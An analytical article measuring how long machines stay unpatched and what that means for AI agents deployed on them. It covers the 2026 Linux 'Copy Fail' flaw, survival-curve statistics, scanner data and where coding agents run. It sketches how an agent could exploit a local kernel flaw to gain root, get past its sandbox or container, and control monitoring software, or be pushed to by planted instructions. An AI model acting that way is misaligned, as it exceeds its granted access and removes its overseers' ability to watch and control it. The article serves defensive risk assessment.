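# Patch delay and the privilege escalation paths open to deployed AI agents

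## Known flaws, fixes and the access an agent starts with

Patch delay is the time a computer stays vulnerable to a software flaw after a fix, or patch, for that flaw has been released. Owners may install a patch the same night or never. Security researchers measured this delay for years with human attackers in mind. Deployed agents, meaning AI models that run commands on a real machine to do work for a user or a company, are a new reason to study it. An agent already has the access to a computer that a human attacker often has to gain before exploiting one of these flaws, because someone put the agent there to work.

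### One flaw and its dates

A flaw in the Linux kernel, nicknamed Copy Fail, became public in spring 2026. The kernel is the core of the operating system and enforces the separation between users and between programs. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use the flaw to gain administrator (root) rights, which is known as local privilege escalation.

The Linux company Red Hat published a timeline of the flaw in its security bulletin *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). The timeline starts on March 23, when the person who reported the flaw wrote privately to the kernel's developers. As is usual, it doesn't include the date of discovery. On April 1 the developers added a patch to the main ("upstream") source code. On April 22 the flaw received a public record in CVE, the catalog that numbers publicly known flaws. On April 29 the person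 who reported it published a technical write-up with working exploit code. Red Hat released its first corrected package on May 4.

A kernel fix protects a machine only after the machine has installed it and restarted. On Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, the automatic update service is on by default and installs security fixes within 24 hours, but the machine keeps running the old kernel until it restarts, as Stanescu (2026) explains in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, a post on Ubuntu's blog. A server that nobody restarts can therefore have the corrected kernel on its disk and stay vulnerable for months. A tool that reads only the list of installed packages would report that server as safe.

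So how long was the patch delay? Take an imaginary Red Hat machine that restarts into the corrected kernel on May 20.

| Clock starts at | Date in 2026 | Days until May 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developers | March 23 | 58 |
| Patch in the kernel's source code | April 1 | 49 |
| CVE record | April 22 | 28 |
| Write-up and exploit code | April 29 | 21 |
| First Red Hat package | May 4 | 16 |

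Only the rows for April 1 and May 4 start from a fix, and they measure different delays. The 49 days from April 1 include the time Red Hat took to prepare a package, which matters to anyone asking how long the machine was vulnerable. The 16 days from May 4 cover only the owner's delay. Published lists also cause confusion. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) gives May 18 as the "release date" of Copy Fail, and a study that counted from that date would find a delay of two days.

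The dates do not always come in this order. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel team normally assigns a number only once a fix is in a stable version. Other software makers may reserve a number long before they have a fix. Some numbers appear in public advisories while their CVE records are still empty. Empirical Security, a company that works on forecasting attacks, counted at least 1,983 of these on October 5, 2026. A study that measures time from the CVE record has no starting date for them.

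### Known vulnerabilities and zero-days

A known vulnerability, or n-day, is a flaw that is public, usually with a CVE number, whether or not a given machine has the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody finds or exploits before the software's maker has published a fix. The boundary between the two is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Copy Fail was a zero-day until April 1. For the next three weeks its patch was in public source code, but no CVE number marked it as a security fix. From April 29 to May 4, Red Hat's customers had no corrected package to install even though exploit code was public, but they could apply a workaround.

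The distinction between zero-days and known vulnerabilities still matters because exploiting them takes different abilities. Finding a zero-day is original research. A known vulnerability comes with a description, a patch and often working exploit code, so an attacker mostly needs to find an unpatched machine. Attackers tend to act soon after disclosure. *BOD 22-01*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on data going back to 2019, reported that fewer than 4% of flaws had ever been used in attacks. Of those, attackers were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Those figures are old, but nothing since then suggests a slower pace.

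### Remote flaws, local flaws and how defenders rank them

An attacker can exploit a remote flaw across a network, in the worst case from anywhere on the internet. Exploiting a local flaw requires the ability to read, write or run things on the machine itself, for example through a login. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0.0 to 10.0 based on a few fixed properties, accounts for this difference in a property called the attack vector. The farther away an attacker can be, the higher the score. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* explains that more people can reach a flaw across a network than can reach one that requires physical access to a device.

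CVSS version 3.1 gives a flaw like Copy Fail a lower score because it requires local access. The formula weights the attack vector at 0.85 for a network attack and 0.55 for a local one. A local flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control scores 7.8, which Red Hat's *Severity ratings* describes as typical. An otherwise identical flaw that is reachable over the network scores 8.8, or 9.8 if the attacker doesn't need an account either. Red Hat's own four-step scale goes further and never rates a flaw Critical, the top step, if it requires local access.

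A difference of one or two points matters because so many flaws score in the same range. According to a message that Openwall (2026) published, 168 kernel flaws received scores on the same Saturday as Copy Fail, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8. At 7.8, Copy Fail did not stand out. Red Hat at first rated it only Moderate, then raised the urgency of its fixes on the day the exploit code appeared.

CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is to mount, but not how likely one is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe an attack using it within the next 30 days (Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*). The training data come from a few security companies with sensors at their customers' sites. The model doesn't use past exploitation as an input, so its estimates are too low for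 flaws that attackers have already used. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version for June 15, 2026, with scores for more than 318,000 CVEs. The new version scored 0.633 on the company's ranking test, up from 0.514 for the previous version. A perfect model would score 1.0 and random guessing about 0.025.

The third instrument, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, lists flaws that attackers have already used or tried to use. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Public exploit code alone does not qualify a flaw, and neither does security research, so a laboratory test in which an AI agent exploits a flaw would not add it to the catalog. CISA added Copy Fail on May 1, two days after its exploit code came out. By Mell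 and Spring's count, the catalog held 1,228 flaws in December 2024, about 0.5% of some 260,000 CVEs, while a study they cite found evidence of attacks for 5%. A flaw's absence from KEV therefore leaves its status unknown, though it is easy to misread as a sign that the flaw is safe.

These tools were built for defenders who have more flaws than they can fix. Their ranking makes sense for the usual attacker, who starts outside the system and can't use a local flaw until he has found another way in.

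A deployed agent already runs commands on the machine as part of its job, so the discount a local flaw receives for being hard to reach does not apply to it. The machine's owner may still be prioritizing patches by a score that includes that discount. The US government's newest patching rules, which CISA (2026) issued in June for federal agencies, show how large the effect can be. Their deadlines depend partly on whether a machine is open to untrusted parties over public networks. According to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, an agency has 14 days to fix a flaw on an exposed machine if the flaw gives total control, is not in KEV and resists automated attack. On an unexposed machine, the fix for the same flaw can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. A developer's laptop with an agent on it would normally count as unexposed.

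An agent's access to an unpatched machine leads to harm only if the agent tries to exceed its rights, either on its own initiative or because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads. Universities have run shared servers for students, who are untrusted local users, for decades, and their administrators have good reason to take local flaws seriously. With AI agents, the same concern extends to machines that used to have one trusted user, such as a programmer's own computer.

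### Where the agent runs

How much access a local flaw would add depends on how the agent is deployed, in particular on whose kernel its commands reach. Three arrangements are common.

| The agent runs in | Kernel | What administrator rights would add |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | The machine's own | Other users' files, system settings, control over security software and logs |
| A container | The host machine's, shared | Through a kernel flaw, possibly the host and the other containers on it |
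| A virtual machine | A separate one | The rest of the virtual machine; the host only through a further flaw |

An agent running in the user's own account can usually read and change whatever the user can, including source code, mail and stored passwords that the user's programs can open. For many purposes, that is already most of the access worth having. Root access would add the parts of the system that the user cannot touch, which in a company include the monitoring software meant to detect problems. Some developers also set up their machines so that administrator commands need no password, which lets an agent there gain root access without exploiting a flaw.

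A container packages a program with its own files and its own view of the system. It can keep an agent away from the user's documents, but it shares the host's kernel, so an agent inside can still reach a flaw in that kernel, and updating the container's software doesn't fix the flaw. Ubuntu's notice on Copy Fail, *USN-8279-1*, warned that a local attacker could "possibly escape a container". But when Stanescu wrote, the public exploit worked on hosts without containers, and nobody had yet published one that broke out of a container.

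A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that became root there would control the simulated computer but would still have to get through the software that separates it from the host. That software has its own flaws and patch delays. UW–Madison's tracker lists one such flaw, Januscape, in the virtualization component of the Linux kernel. The entry dates from July 7, 2026, and a patch and exploit code are both public, with no known attacks. For an agent in a virtual machine, the patch dates of both the virtual machine and the host matter, and different people may be responsible for each. Container software on Macs generally runs containers inside a small Linux virtual machine, so agents described as running "in a container" can have different degrees of separation from the host.

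### How to read a survival curve

Studies of patch delay mainly use survival curves, a tool from medicine. A survival curve plots the share of vulnerable machines that still lack the fix on each day after the starting date. The half-life is the first day on which that share is one half or less.

Suppose a study follows 100 vulnerable machines for 90 days from the release of a fix. On day 5, 40 of them install it. Another 15 install it on day 30 and 15 more on day 60. The remaining 30 are still vulnerable when the study ends. The curve drops from 100% to 60% on day 5, to 45% on day 30 and to 30% on day 60, and stays there. The half-life is 30 days, because that is when the curve first falls below 50%.

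If the researchers look only at the 70 machines with a repair date, the median delay is 5 days and the average is about 22. These figures leave out the other 30 machines, which have no recorded delay because they were still unrepaired after 90 days. Counting each of those as 90 days, the shortest delay possible, raises the average to 42.5 days, and the true average is higher still. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the researcher knows the delay exceeds some number of days but not by how much.

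Some machines also drop out of the data partway through, because somebody sells a laptop or switches off the reporting software. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each machine for as long as it remains in the data. On each date when machines install the fix, the estimated share still vulnerable is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number that install it that day and *n* is the number that were vulnerable and still in the data just before. In the example, 60 machines are vulnerable after day 5. If 20 of them drop out on day 20, and 10 of the remaining 40 install the fix on day 30, the estimate becomes 0.60 × (1 − 10/40) = 0.45, or 45%. Counting the missing machines as fixed would have given 30%, and counting them as vulnerable 50%. The method assumes that the missing machines would have installed the fix at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful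 if neglected machines are the most likely to drop out.

Even a correct half-life doesn't show how long the slowest machines take to get patched. In a second group of 100 machines, 55 might install the fix on day 30 and the other 45 on day 31. The half-life is again 30 days, yet by day 90 this group has no vulnerable machines and the first has 30. The term is also a little misleading because it comes from radioactive decay, where each further half-life halves what is left, and patching doesn't follow that pattern. In the data behind Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, a summary of several years of company records, firms closed half of their vulnerabilities in the first month, but 16% stayed open for more than a year. Steady decay with a half-life of 30 days would have left about 0.02%. Cyentia's curve counts vulnerabilities, not machines, so that 16% could be concentrated on a few neglected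 computers or spread across nearly all of them, which makes a big difference to someone deciding where to run an agent.

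## Records from individual machines, including developers' computers

The most direct way to measure patch delay is to look at the files on each computer. Security software already does this to check new programs for malware, so a security company with millions of customers accumulates a dated record of which version of a program arrived on which machine. Two large studies used such records from the security company Symantec, covering 2008 to 2012 and 2015 to 2017. Nothing as detailed seems to have appeared since. For 2025 and 2026, there are only shorter reports from companies that sell software for managing work computers.

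### Ten programs on 8.4 million PCs

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs over five years, on 8.4 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. The programs included four browsers, Adobe's Flash Player and Reader, Microsoft Word and the network analysis tool Wireshark. The researchers identified the version each program file belonged to and used public databases to find which flaws each version had. Because a new version often fixes several flaws, they grouped the flaws that the same version fixed and drew one survival curve per group. They measured time from the start of patching, which they estimated from the versions present on the machines.

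The median time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 45 days. That median covers only the 78% of groups that reached the halfway point before the data ended, so it is probably too low for the whole set. Within 30 days, 29% of the groups had reached that point, and within 100 days, 54% had.

Patching speed depended heavily on how a program updated. Chrome, which installed new versions without asking, was patched on half of its machines in 15 days, but took 246 days to reach 90%. Wireshark users had to update by hand, and by the end of 2012 no group of Wireshark flaws had been patched on half of the machines, even flaws from 2008. Dübendorfer and Frei had earlier found 97% of active Chrome copies on a new version within 21 days, but they counted only browsers that contacted Google's servers. Nappa and colleagues also counted installed copies that people rarely opened.

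The main strength of this kind of record is that it captures the real state of a computer, including forgotten programs and whether an administrator has turned off automatic updates. However, it leaves out computers without Symantec's software, as well as all Macs and Linux workstations. A new file on the disk doesn't prove that the new code is running, since an updated kernel, for example, may still need a restart. A version number also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw, because antivirus software or a sandbox might block the attack first.

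The researchers also measured how many machines had the fix by the time an exploit appeared, using exploit dates for 54 of the vulnerabilities from antivirus detections and a public exploit database. On those dates, between 11% and 100% of the affected machines were still vulnerable, with a median of 86%. Exploits usually exist for a while before anyone records them, so the median share of machines patched when an exploit first existed was at most 14%. Some of the 54 were zero-days, for which hardly any machine could have had a fix. The researchers did not measure how many of the vulnerable machines were successfully attacked.

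The numbers from Nappa and colleagues are good evidence about users' habits and the effect of automatic updates, but only indirect evidence about privilege escalation by a deployed agent. A flaw in a browser or document reader typically lets an outsider run code as the person who opened the page or file, which an agent in that person's account can do anyway. Flaws in the operating system could add to the agent's rights, but the researchers chose to leave operating systems out.

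### The same flaw in two programs

Programs often share code, so one flaw can need several patches. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code that two of their ten programs had in common. The two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days, and on the same day in only seven cases. Most of the pairs (69) were Firefox and Thunderbird, which come from the same organization, so delays occur even without rival companies involved. The researchers found that the range of these gaps largely overlapped with the range of times from disclosure to the first recorded exploit, which had a median of 19 days. Attackers could therefore have a working exploit while the second program still had no fix.

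In *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*, Dumitraș describes a flaw from April 2011 that affected both Flash Player and Adobe Reader, because Reader contained a copy of the Flash code. Patching began three days after disclosure for Flash and nine days after for Reader. Half of the machines with vulnerable copies of Reader were patched within 152 days. Flash was fixed earlier, but fewer than half of its vulnerable machines had been patched when the data ended. Someone who had updated one of the two programs might reasonably have thought the problem was gone. Machines could also become vulnerable again because printer drivers, for example, often installed an old version of Reader so that the user could open the manual.

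Flash is gone, but AI code editors have the same problem. Cursor and Windsurf, two popular ones, are modified copies ("forks") of Microsoft's editor VS Code. VS Code is built with Electron, a framework for desktop programs that contains Chromium, the engine of the Chrome browser. A Chromium fix has to pass through Electron and the fork's release process before a developer gets it.

In 2025 OX Security's *The curse of the fork* reported that Cursor and Windsurf were both running Chromium versions six major releases behind the latest one, while VS Code itself had kept up. OX Security counted at least 80 known vulnerabilities in the older engine and listed four of them as being in CISA's KEV catalog. By October, *Cursor, Windsurf IDEs riddled with 94+ n-day Chromium vulnerabilities* (Orman, 2025) gave a count of at least 94 in its headline. OX Security cautions that a browser flaw may not apply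 to a desktop program that uses the same engine. An editor doesn't constantly open arbitrary websites. The counts are therefore an upper limit on the number of usable flaws, and the real number could be far smaller.

In early 2026, *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, reported that Cursor had Chromium 142 when Chrome was at 144. Another user complained in *Urgent* that the VS Code version underneath Cursor was about five months old. That summer, *Please bump the underlying VS Code Extension API / Electron version* reported that Cursor was on Chromium 144 while the newest Electron used Chromium 150. A Cursor staff member replied that VS Code had not moved to that Electron version either, and that Cursor waits for VS Code because new engine versions bring their own bugs. The staff member also said that Cursor continuously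 backports security fixes, adding them to the older version without changing the version number.

If Cursor's maker has backported fixes to the older VS Code versions it builds on, a count of flaws by version number would be too high, perhaps by a lot. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked which fixes it had backported. In October 2026 Cursor was still on VS Code 1.128, while Microsoft's own editor was on 1.134. These are the versions being shipped, and developers who put off updating the editor will be further behind. How many developers do that is unknown.

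### Companies and their servers

Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues (2019), in *Mind Your Own Business*, used Symantec's records from April 2015 to December 2017 to study 28,000 enterprises with 82 million client computers, meaning the desktops and laptops that people work on. To study patching, they used more precise logs from 23 million of those computers and followed 12 programs. They also examined 73 million public-facing servers from the outside, using internet scans that record the software named in each server's response. For both computers and servers, they measured delay from the patch's release.

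| Software | Days to 50% patched | Days to 90% patched |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 18 | 78 |
| Firefox | 25 | 161 |
| Internet Explorer | 47 | 138 |
| Adobe Reader | 78 | 234 |
| Windows Media Player | 147 | 314 |
| Average, 12 client programs | 67 | 200 |
| OpenSSH (remote login to servers) | 22 | 317 |
| Average, 112 server programs | 56 | 282 |

On these averages, servers reach 50% patched slightly sooner than client computers but reach 90% much later. The difference at 50% depends on how the client programs are weighted. A plain average of the 12 client programs is 56 days to 50% and 166 days to 90%, so the published client average must give extra weight to some of the slower programs. With the plain average, clients and servers take the same time to reach 50%, but servers still take longer to reach 90%. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that servers lag because server programs seldom update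 automatically. About 1.5 million of the 17.9 million servers with a vulnerable program received no upgrade during the two and a half years of scans.

A bigger problem with the client figures is that the researchers left out computers that never installed a given patch, which a Kaplan–Meier estimate would have included. Some of these computers had merely dropped out of the data. The average number excluded per vulnerability was 1.7 million of 10.2 million machines for Chrome and 11 million of 15.8 million for Internet Explorer. So "90% patched after 138 days" means 90% of the machines that ever recorded a fix, and nobody knows how many of the others stayed vulnerable.

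Among enterprises with at least 1,000 machines, the ten fastest took under 10 days to patch 90% of their machines, averaged over all the programs, and the ten slowest took around 500 days. A company's industry was a weak predictor of its speed. The fastest company, at five days, was in hotels, restaurants and leisure, which ranked near the bottom as an industry, and the slowest was in capital markets, which ranked near the top. Software companies were somewhat faster than average, taking 55 days to patch half their machines and 160 days to patch 90%. An average across thousands of companies is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would find on any one company's machines.

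Three of the four programs that appear in both studies reached 90% patched sooner in these enterprises than on the computers Nappa and colleagues studied. Chrome's time fell from 246 days to 78. Companies may patch faster than private users, but the enterprise data also comes from a later period, which could explain the difference just as well. The sample also overrepresents careful companies, since every company in it was paying for security software.

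### Work computers in 2025 and 2026

Both studies are old. More programs update themselves now than in 2017, and Windows 10 and 11 have replaced the Windows 7 that most of those enterprises ran. Comparable recent figures for ordinary browsers on work computers do not seem to be public, but some are available for operating systems, which matter more for privilege escalation.

Absolute Security sells software that keeps security tools working on company PCs. Its *Resilience Risk Index 2025* (2025) gave an average patch delay of 56 days for Windows 10 and 11. For 2026, its release *Cybercriminals Have Open Access to Enterprise PCs 76 Days Per Year* gave 127 days, based on data from millions of machines, but a copy of the release on the news site Cybersecurity Dive (Absolute Security, 2026) gave 256 days.

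Either number is hard to reconcile with the details. According to Help Net Security's *Your security stack looks fine from the dashboard and that’s the problem*, about 10% of the machines still ran Windows 10 in early 2026. Microsoft had ended general security updates for it in October 2025, so those machines were about 150 days behind because no newer update existed for them. On Windows 11, the delay ranged from 32 days in finance to 78 in media and telecom and 81 in education. Even if every Windows 11 machine were as far behind as those in education, the average over all machines would be only 88 days. Absolute Security must have averaged in some other way, and the sector figures are safer to use than the headline figure.

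Even those do not measure patch delay as a survival curve would. "Patch age" appears to be the number of days since a machine's last update. Microsoft releases its regular Windows updates monthly, so a computer that installs each one on the day it comes out would still have an average patch age of about two weeks. Machines in finance, which average 32 days, are therefore perhaps a couple of weeks late, and those in education more than two months. Patch age rose in every sector from 2025 to 2026.

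The Windows 10 machines are different because waiting will not fix them. Kotzias and colleagues had seen the same problem with Windows XP, which 43% of the enterprises they studied still ran on at least one computer in 2017, three years after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

Jamf's *Security 360* (2026) covers more than 150,000 work Macs at the end of 2025. Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, found that 41% had a "critically out-of-date" operating system and 73% had at least one vulnerable app. It did not publish what it counts as critical or how long the machines had been in that state, so the figures can't be used to calculate patch delay. They do show that work Macs are commonly missing macOS updates. One of the 2025 flaws Jamf singled out was in the macOS kernel and has since been patched. It could give an app root privileges and scored 7.8, the same as Copy Fail.

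### Developers' computers

Almost everything above is about office computers in general. Only Nappa and colleagues measured developers' computers separately, sorting machines by the software installed on them. They counted a computer as a developer's if it had software such as Visual Studio, Eclipse, Python or Git. The table gives the median number of days until half of the vulnerable machines had the fix.

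| Computers | All ten programs | Firefox | Adobe Reader | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts (369) | 18 | 13 | 27 | 51 |
| Software developers (32,978) | 24 | 23 | 68 | 114 |
| Business professionals (112,641) | 30 | 25 | 103 | 201 |
| All users | 45 | 36 | 188 | 247 |

Developers patched about twice as fast as users overall, and almost three times as fast for Reader. The researchers inferred that developers are more aware of security, which is plausible. But this is one result from Windows machines before 2013, and it concerns the kind of program that now mostly updates itself. It does not measure how quickly developers install operating system updates, which often force a restart in the middle of work. Many developers today use Macs or Linux. The Mac data do not separate developers from other employees, and no host records of this kind exist for Linux workstations.

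### Where coding agents run

Agents have spread quickly on these machines. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals surveyed in late April 2026 used AI agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. It also found that 37% used them daily and 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own. Stack Overflow did not ask whether the agents ran in the user's account, a container or a virtual machine. No other survey seems to have asked either, so the little evidence available comes mostly from the makers' descriptions of their products.

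Coding agents usually start with access to the user's own account. They run command-line tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user", according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Claude Code, one of the most widely used, has access to the user's files, command line and network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). At first it asked for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid.

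Anthropic then added an operating system sandbox to Claude Code. By default, the sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections. This restricts what an agent in a user's account can do, but the machine's own kernel enforces the limits, so an unpatched kernel flaw could undermine them, as with a container.

Whether a sandbox is on depends on the product and the machine. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI came with sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows, while Claude Code users had to switch theirs on. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announced the feature first for macOS and for individual subscribers, with company accounts to follow. The editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, except in ordinary Windows shells, where the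 feature does not work. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the features a sandbox needs may be missing inside a container, and that the agent may then silently run with less protection.

The security company UpGuard (2026) found some direct evidence of what developers allow in 18,470 Claude Code settings files, which it collected from public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 14.5% of the files, the user had let the agent run any Python program without asking, and in 22.2%, the user had let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers normally keep these files private, so the people who published them may be less careful than most. The files also don't show whether the agent ran in a disposable virtual machine, where deleting files does little harm.

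Virtual machines for agents are available. Anthropic's Cowork, a product for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. *SideKernel* (2026) compares several Mac tools that put a coding agent in a small virtual machine, but it gives no figures on how many people use them. Agent makers also run agents in virtual machines on their own servers. Anthropic gives each cloud session of Claude Code a virtual machine that it reclaims after a period of inactivity. Cursor does much the same with its cloud agents, which it says now create more than 30% of the code changes it merges internally.

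Developers were already moving work off their own computers before that. In a survey by Docker (2025), which sells container software, 64% said their main development setup was not local. For an agent in such a setup, the laptop's patch state matters less than that of a server, which the developer may never see and somebody else has to patch. Symantec's client records would not include that server, and an internet scan would find it only if it faced the public network.

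## Records from company scanners and scans of the internet

Companies with many computers usually use a vulnerability scanner to find unpatched software. The scanner logs in to each machine, or gets reports from a small program installed there, and compares the machine's software with a database of known flaws. Each flaw detected on a machine is a separate finding, which closes when a later scan no longer detects the flaw. Companies that sell scanners keep these records for thousands of customers, and their data are much more recent than Symantec's.

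The largest collections of scan records published in 2026 cover only flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. Companies have the most reason to fix these because attackers have already used them, so patching is probably slower for most other flaws.

### Flaws patched on every machine

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of the telecom company's annual study of data breaches, combined scanner records from more than 13,000 organizations. For every KEV flaw that scanners had found in an organization, including old flaws, Verizon checked whether the organization had patched all, some or none of the affected machines.

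| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched on all affected machines | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws patched on some | 50% | 58% |
| Flaws patched on none | 12% | 16% |
| Median days until all machines were patched | 32 | 43 |
| Median number of KEV flaws per organization | 11 | 16 |

Patching every machine is a demanding standard, since a company that fixes 999 of 1,000 computers has only partly patched the flaw. Verizon accepts that there may be good reasons to leave some machines unpatched.

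The 43-day figure covers only flaws that a company finished patching, because it measures the time from the first detection until the last affected machine has the fix. Verizon calculated a median for each company and then took the median of those. That calculation used 10,597 organizations, while the count of flaws per organization used 13,773. Most of the roughly 3,000 organizations left out had presumably not finished patching any flaw. If Verizon had included flaws that were not fully patched, as a survival curve does, it would have had no half-life to report, because companies had fully patched only 26% of the flaws. Some of the remaining flaws were detected late in the year, though, and companies may have finished patching them since.

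Measuring delay from detection also leaves out any delay before the flaw was detected. If a company first scans an old server in June 2025, the delay for every flaw on it is counted from then, even if a fix came out in 2021. Measured from the release of the fix, as in the two Symantec studies, the delay for a flaw fixed in 2021 would be more than three years longer.

Verizon blames the worse results mainly on overload, since the median organization had almost 50% more KEV flaws to deal with than the year before. The median was 16 flaws, but the average was about 37, based on Verizon's 515,170 combinations of a flaw and an organization. The 26% therefore mostly reflects organizations with many KEV flaws. These are probably the larger ones, where a flaw is harder to fix completely because it can be on thousands of machines.

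### A billion findings from Qualys

Verizon also published a survival curve that counts each affected machine separately. The records came from Qualys, which sells scanners and patching software. Qualys' longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), covers 1.01 billion findings from more than 10,000 organizations over four years, each running from November to October. The table gives the share of findings still open after CISA added the flaw to KEV.

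| Days since KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the latest year, the half-life was between one and four weeks. About a third of the findings were still open after four weeks and 9% after a year. Progress had nearly stopped by then, with the open share falling only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Some 47 million findings were in that last 9%, and Qualys suspects they stayed open because of old systems, unclear ownership and limits on when staff may change a machine. The true share may be a little higher, because Qualys could not follow flaws listed near the end of the period for a full year.

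The main text of the same report gives different figures for day 7, with 56% of findings open in 2022 and 63% in 2025. Qualys says the figures may differ slightly because the main text uses calendar years. But at about 90 days the main text has 12% open for 2025, where the table has 21%, and a shift of two months is unlikely to explain that gap. More likely, the main text counts only findings that eventually closed. In the table's data for 2024–25, 8.9% of findings were still open when observation ended. Without them, the table's figures become 65% at day 7 and 13% at day 91, close to the main text. The same correction for the first year gives 57% at day 7, against the published 56%. If this is right, the widely quoted rise from 56% to 63% leaves out the machines that stayed vulnerable longest.

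Whether patching got worse depends on the date from which delay is counted. Qualys also measured from the day a scanner first detected each flaw. Measured this way, the share still open at day 7 fell slightly, from 62.1% in the first year to 60.2% in the last. The first year is also a poor baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalog.

The change from 2023–24 to 2024–25 is a fairer comparison. The share open at day 7 rose by 8 points counting from the KEV listing, but by only 2 points counting from detection. More than 5 of the 8 points were already present on day 0. Some companies patch a flaw before CISA lists it, and Qualys counts those findings as closed on the day of the listing. The share of such findings fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Qualys points to the growing volume of work, which is plausible, but the share would also fall if CISA listed flaws sooner after their fixes came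 out, because companies working at the same speed would have had less time to patch.

### Did companies slow down?

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who leads threat research at Qualys, argues that companies patch as quickly as before but have too much to patch. Abbasi points out that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days while the number of findings grew from 296 million to 527 million in a year.

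The 9-day median can't establish that, because it covers only closed findings. The average also leaves out open findings. It fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, but the share of findings that closed also fell, from 96.4% to 91.1%, so some of the slowest cases may have dropped out of the average. The detection clock is stronger evidence for Abbasi's view, since it includes open findings and shows only a small change in the first week.

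Verizon noticed that every year, 60% to 70% of KEV findings were still open after a week, and suggested that this might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), by a former CISA section chief who now works for a security company, takes up the idea and concludes that no large organization can fix every KEV flaw within a week using current tools. That seems a fair description of how companies now work, but it is not a technical limit, since the fastest enterprises that Kotzias and colleagues studied did much better. Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that companies should automate their patching. That may still be right, since Nappa and colleagues had also found that programs with automatic updates were patched much sooner.

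Qualys also left out of the scanner records any findings that customers had marked as ignored or disabled. A company that decides not to fix a flaw may mark it this way, which removes the machine from the survival curve even though it is still vulnerable.

### Laptops, servers and development tools

The averages combine machines that companies patch at very different speeds. Qualys compared 52 KEV flaws for which it had a full record of when attacks began. For flaws on desktops, laptops and other client machines, the median time to close a finding was consistently under 14 days. For what Qualys calls infrastructure, the median was often several months, including 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server and 232 for one in Cisco's network equipment.

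Averages for the same flaws were often much higher than medians. Closed findings of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a Java framework, took a median of 49 days to resolve but an average of 266, because the slowest took far longer than the rest.

The 52 flaws are not a random sample, because Qualys needed complete records of attacks, and it acknowledges that this favors flaws that drew a lot of attention. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it is much wider than the one Kotzias and colleagues found between client and server programs. The kinds of software probably explain the difference, since the slow cases in Qualys's data are products that a company may have to take offline to update.

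A laptop with a coding agent belongs in the fast group, but a company server that runs an agent does not necessarily belong in the slow infrastructure group, which consists of application servers, backup systems and network equipment. A plain Linux server may run none of these products, and its kernel follows its own update schedule.

Tenable, another contributor to Verizon's report, grouped KEV flaws by type of product. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that development tools had the highest share of unpatched machines, followed by virtualization software and tools for managing computers remotely. The first two categories are directly relevant to coding agents, which work on machines with development tools and sometimes inside virtual machines. But "development tools" may mean mostly servers. For example, one of Qualys's 52 flaws is in Jenkins, a server that builds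 and tests programmers' code. That flaw had a median of 63 days and an average of 146.

Tenable also found that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. This is hard to reconcile with Qualys's figure of 9% after a year, since both companies sell scanners and both looked at KEV flaws in roughly the same period. The figures probably differ because the companies averaged differently. Tenable gives an average percentage for each category, so a flaw in a rare product can count as much as a Windows flaw on millions of computers. Qualys counts every finding equally, so its total mostly reflects widespread software, much of which updates itself. Tenable's figure may be the better guide for a machine with unusual software.

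### All flaws, including minor ones

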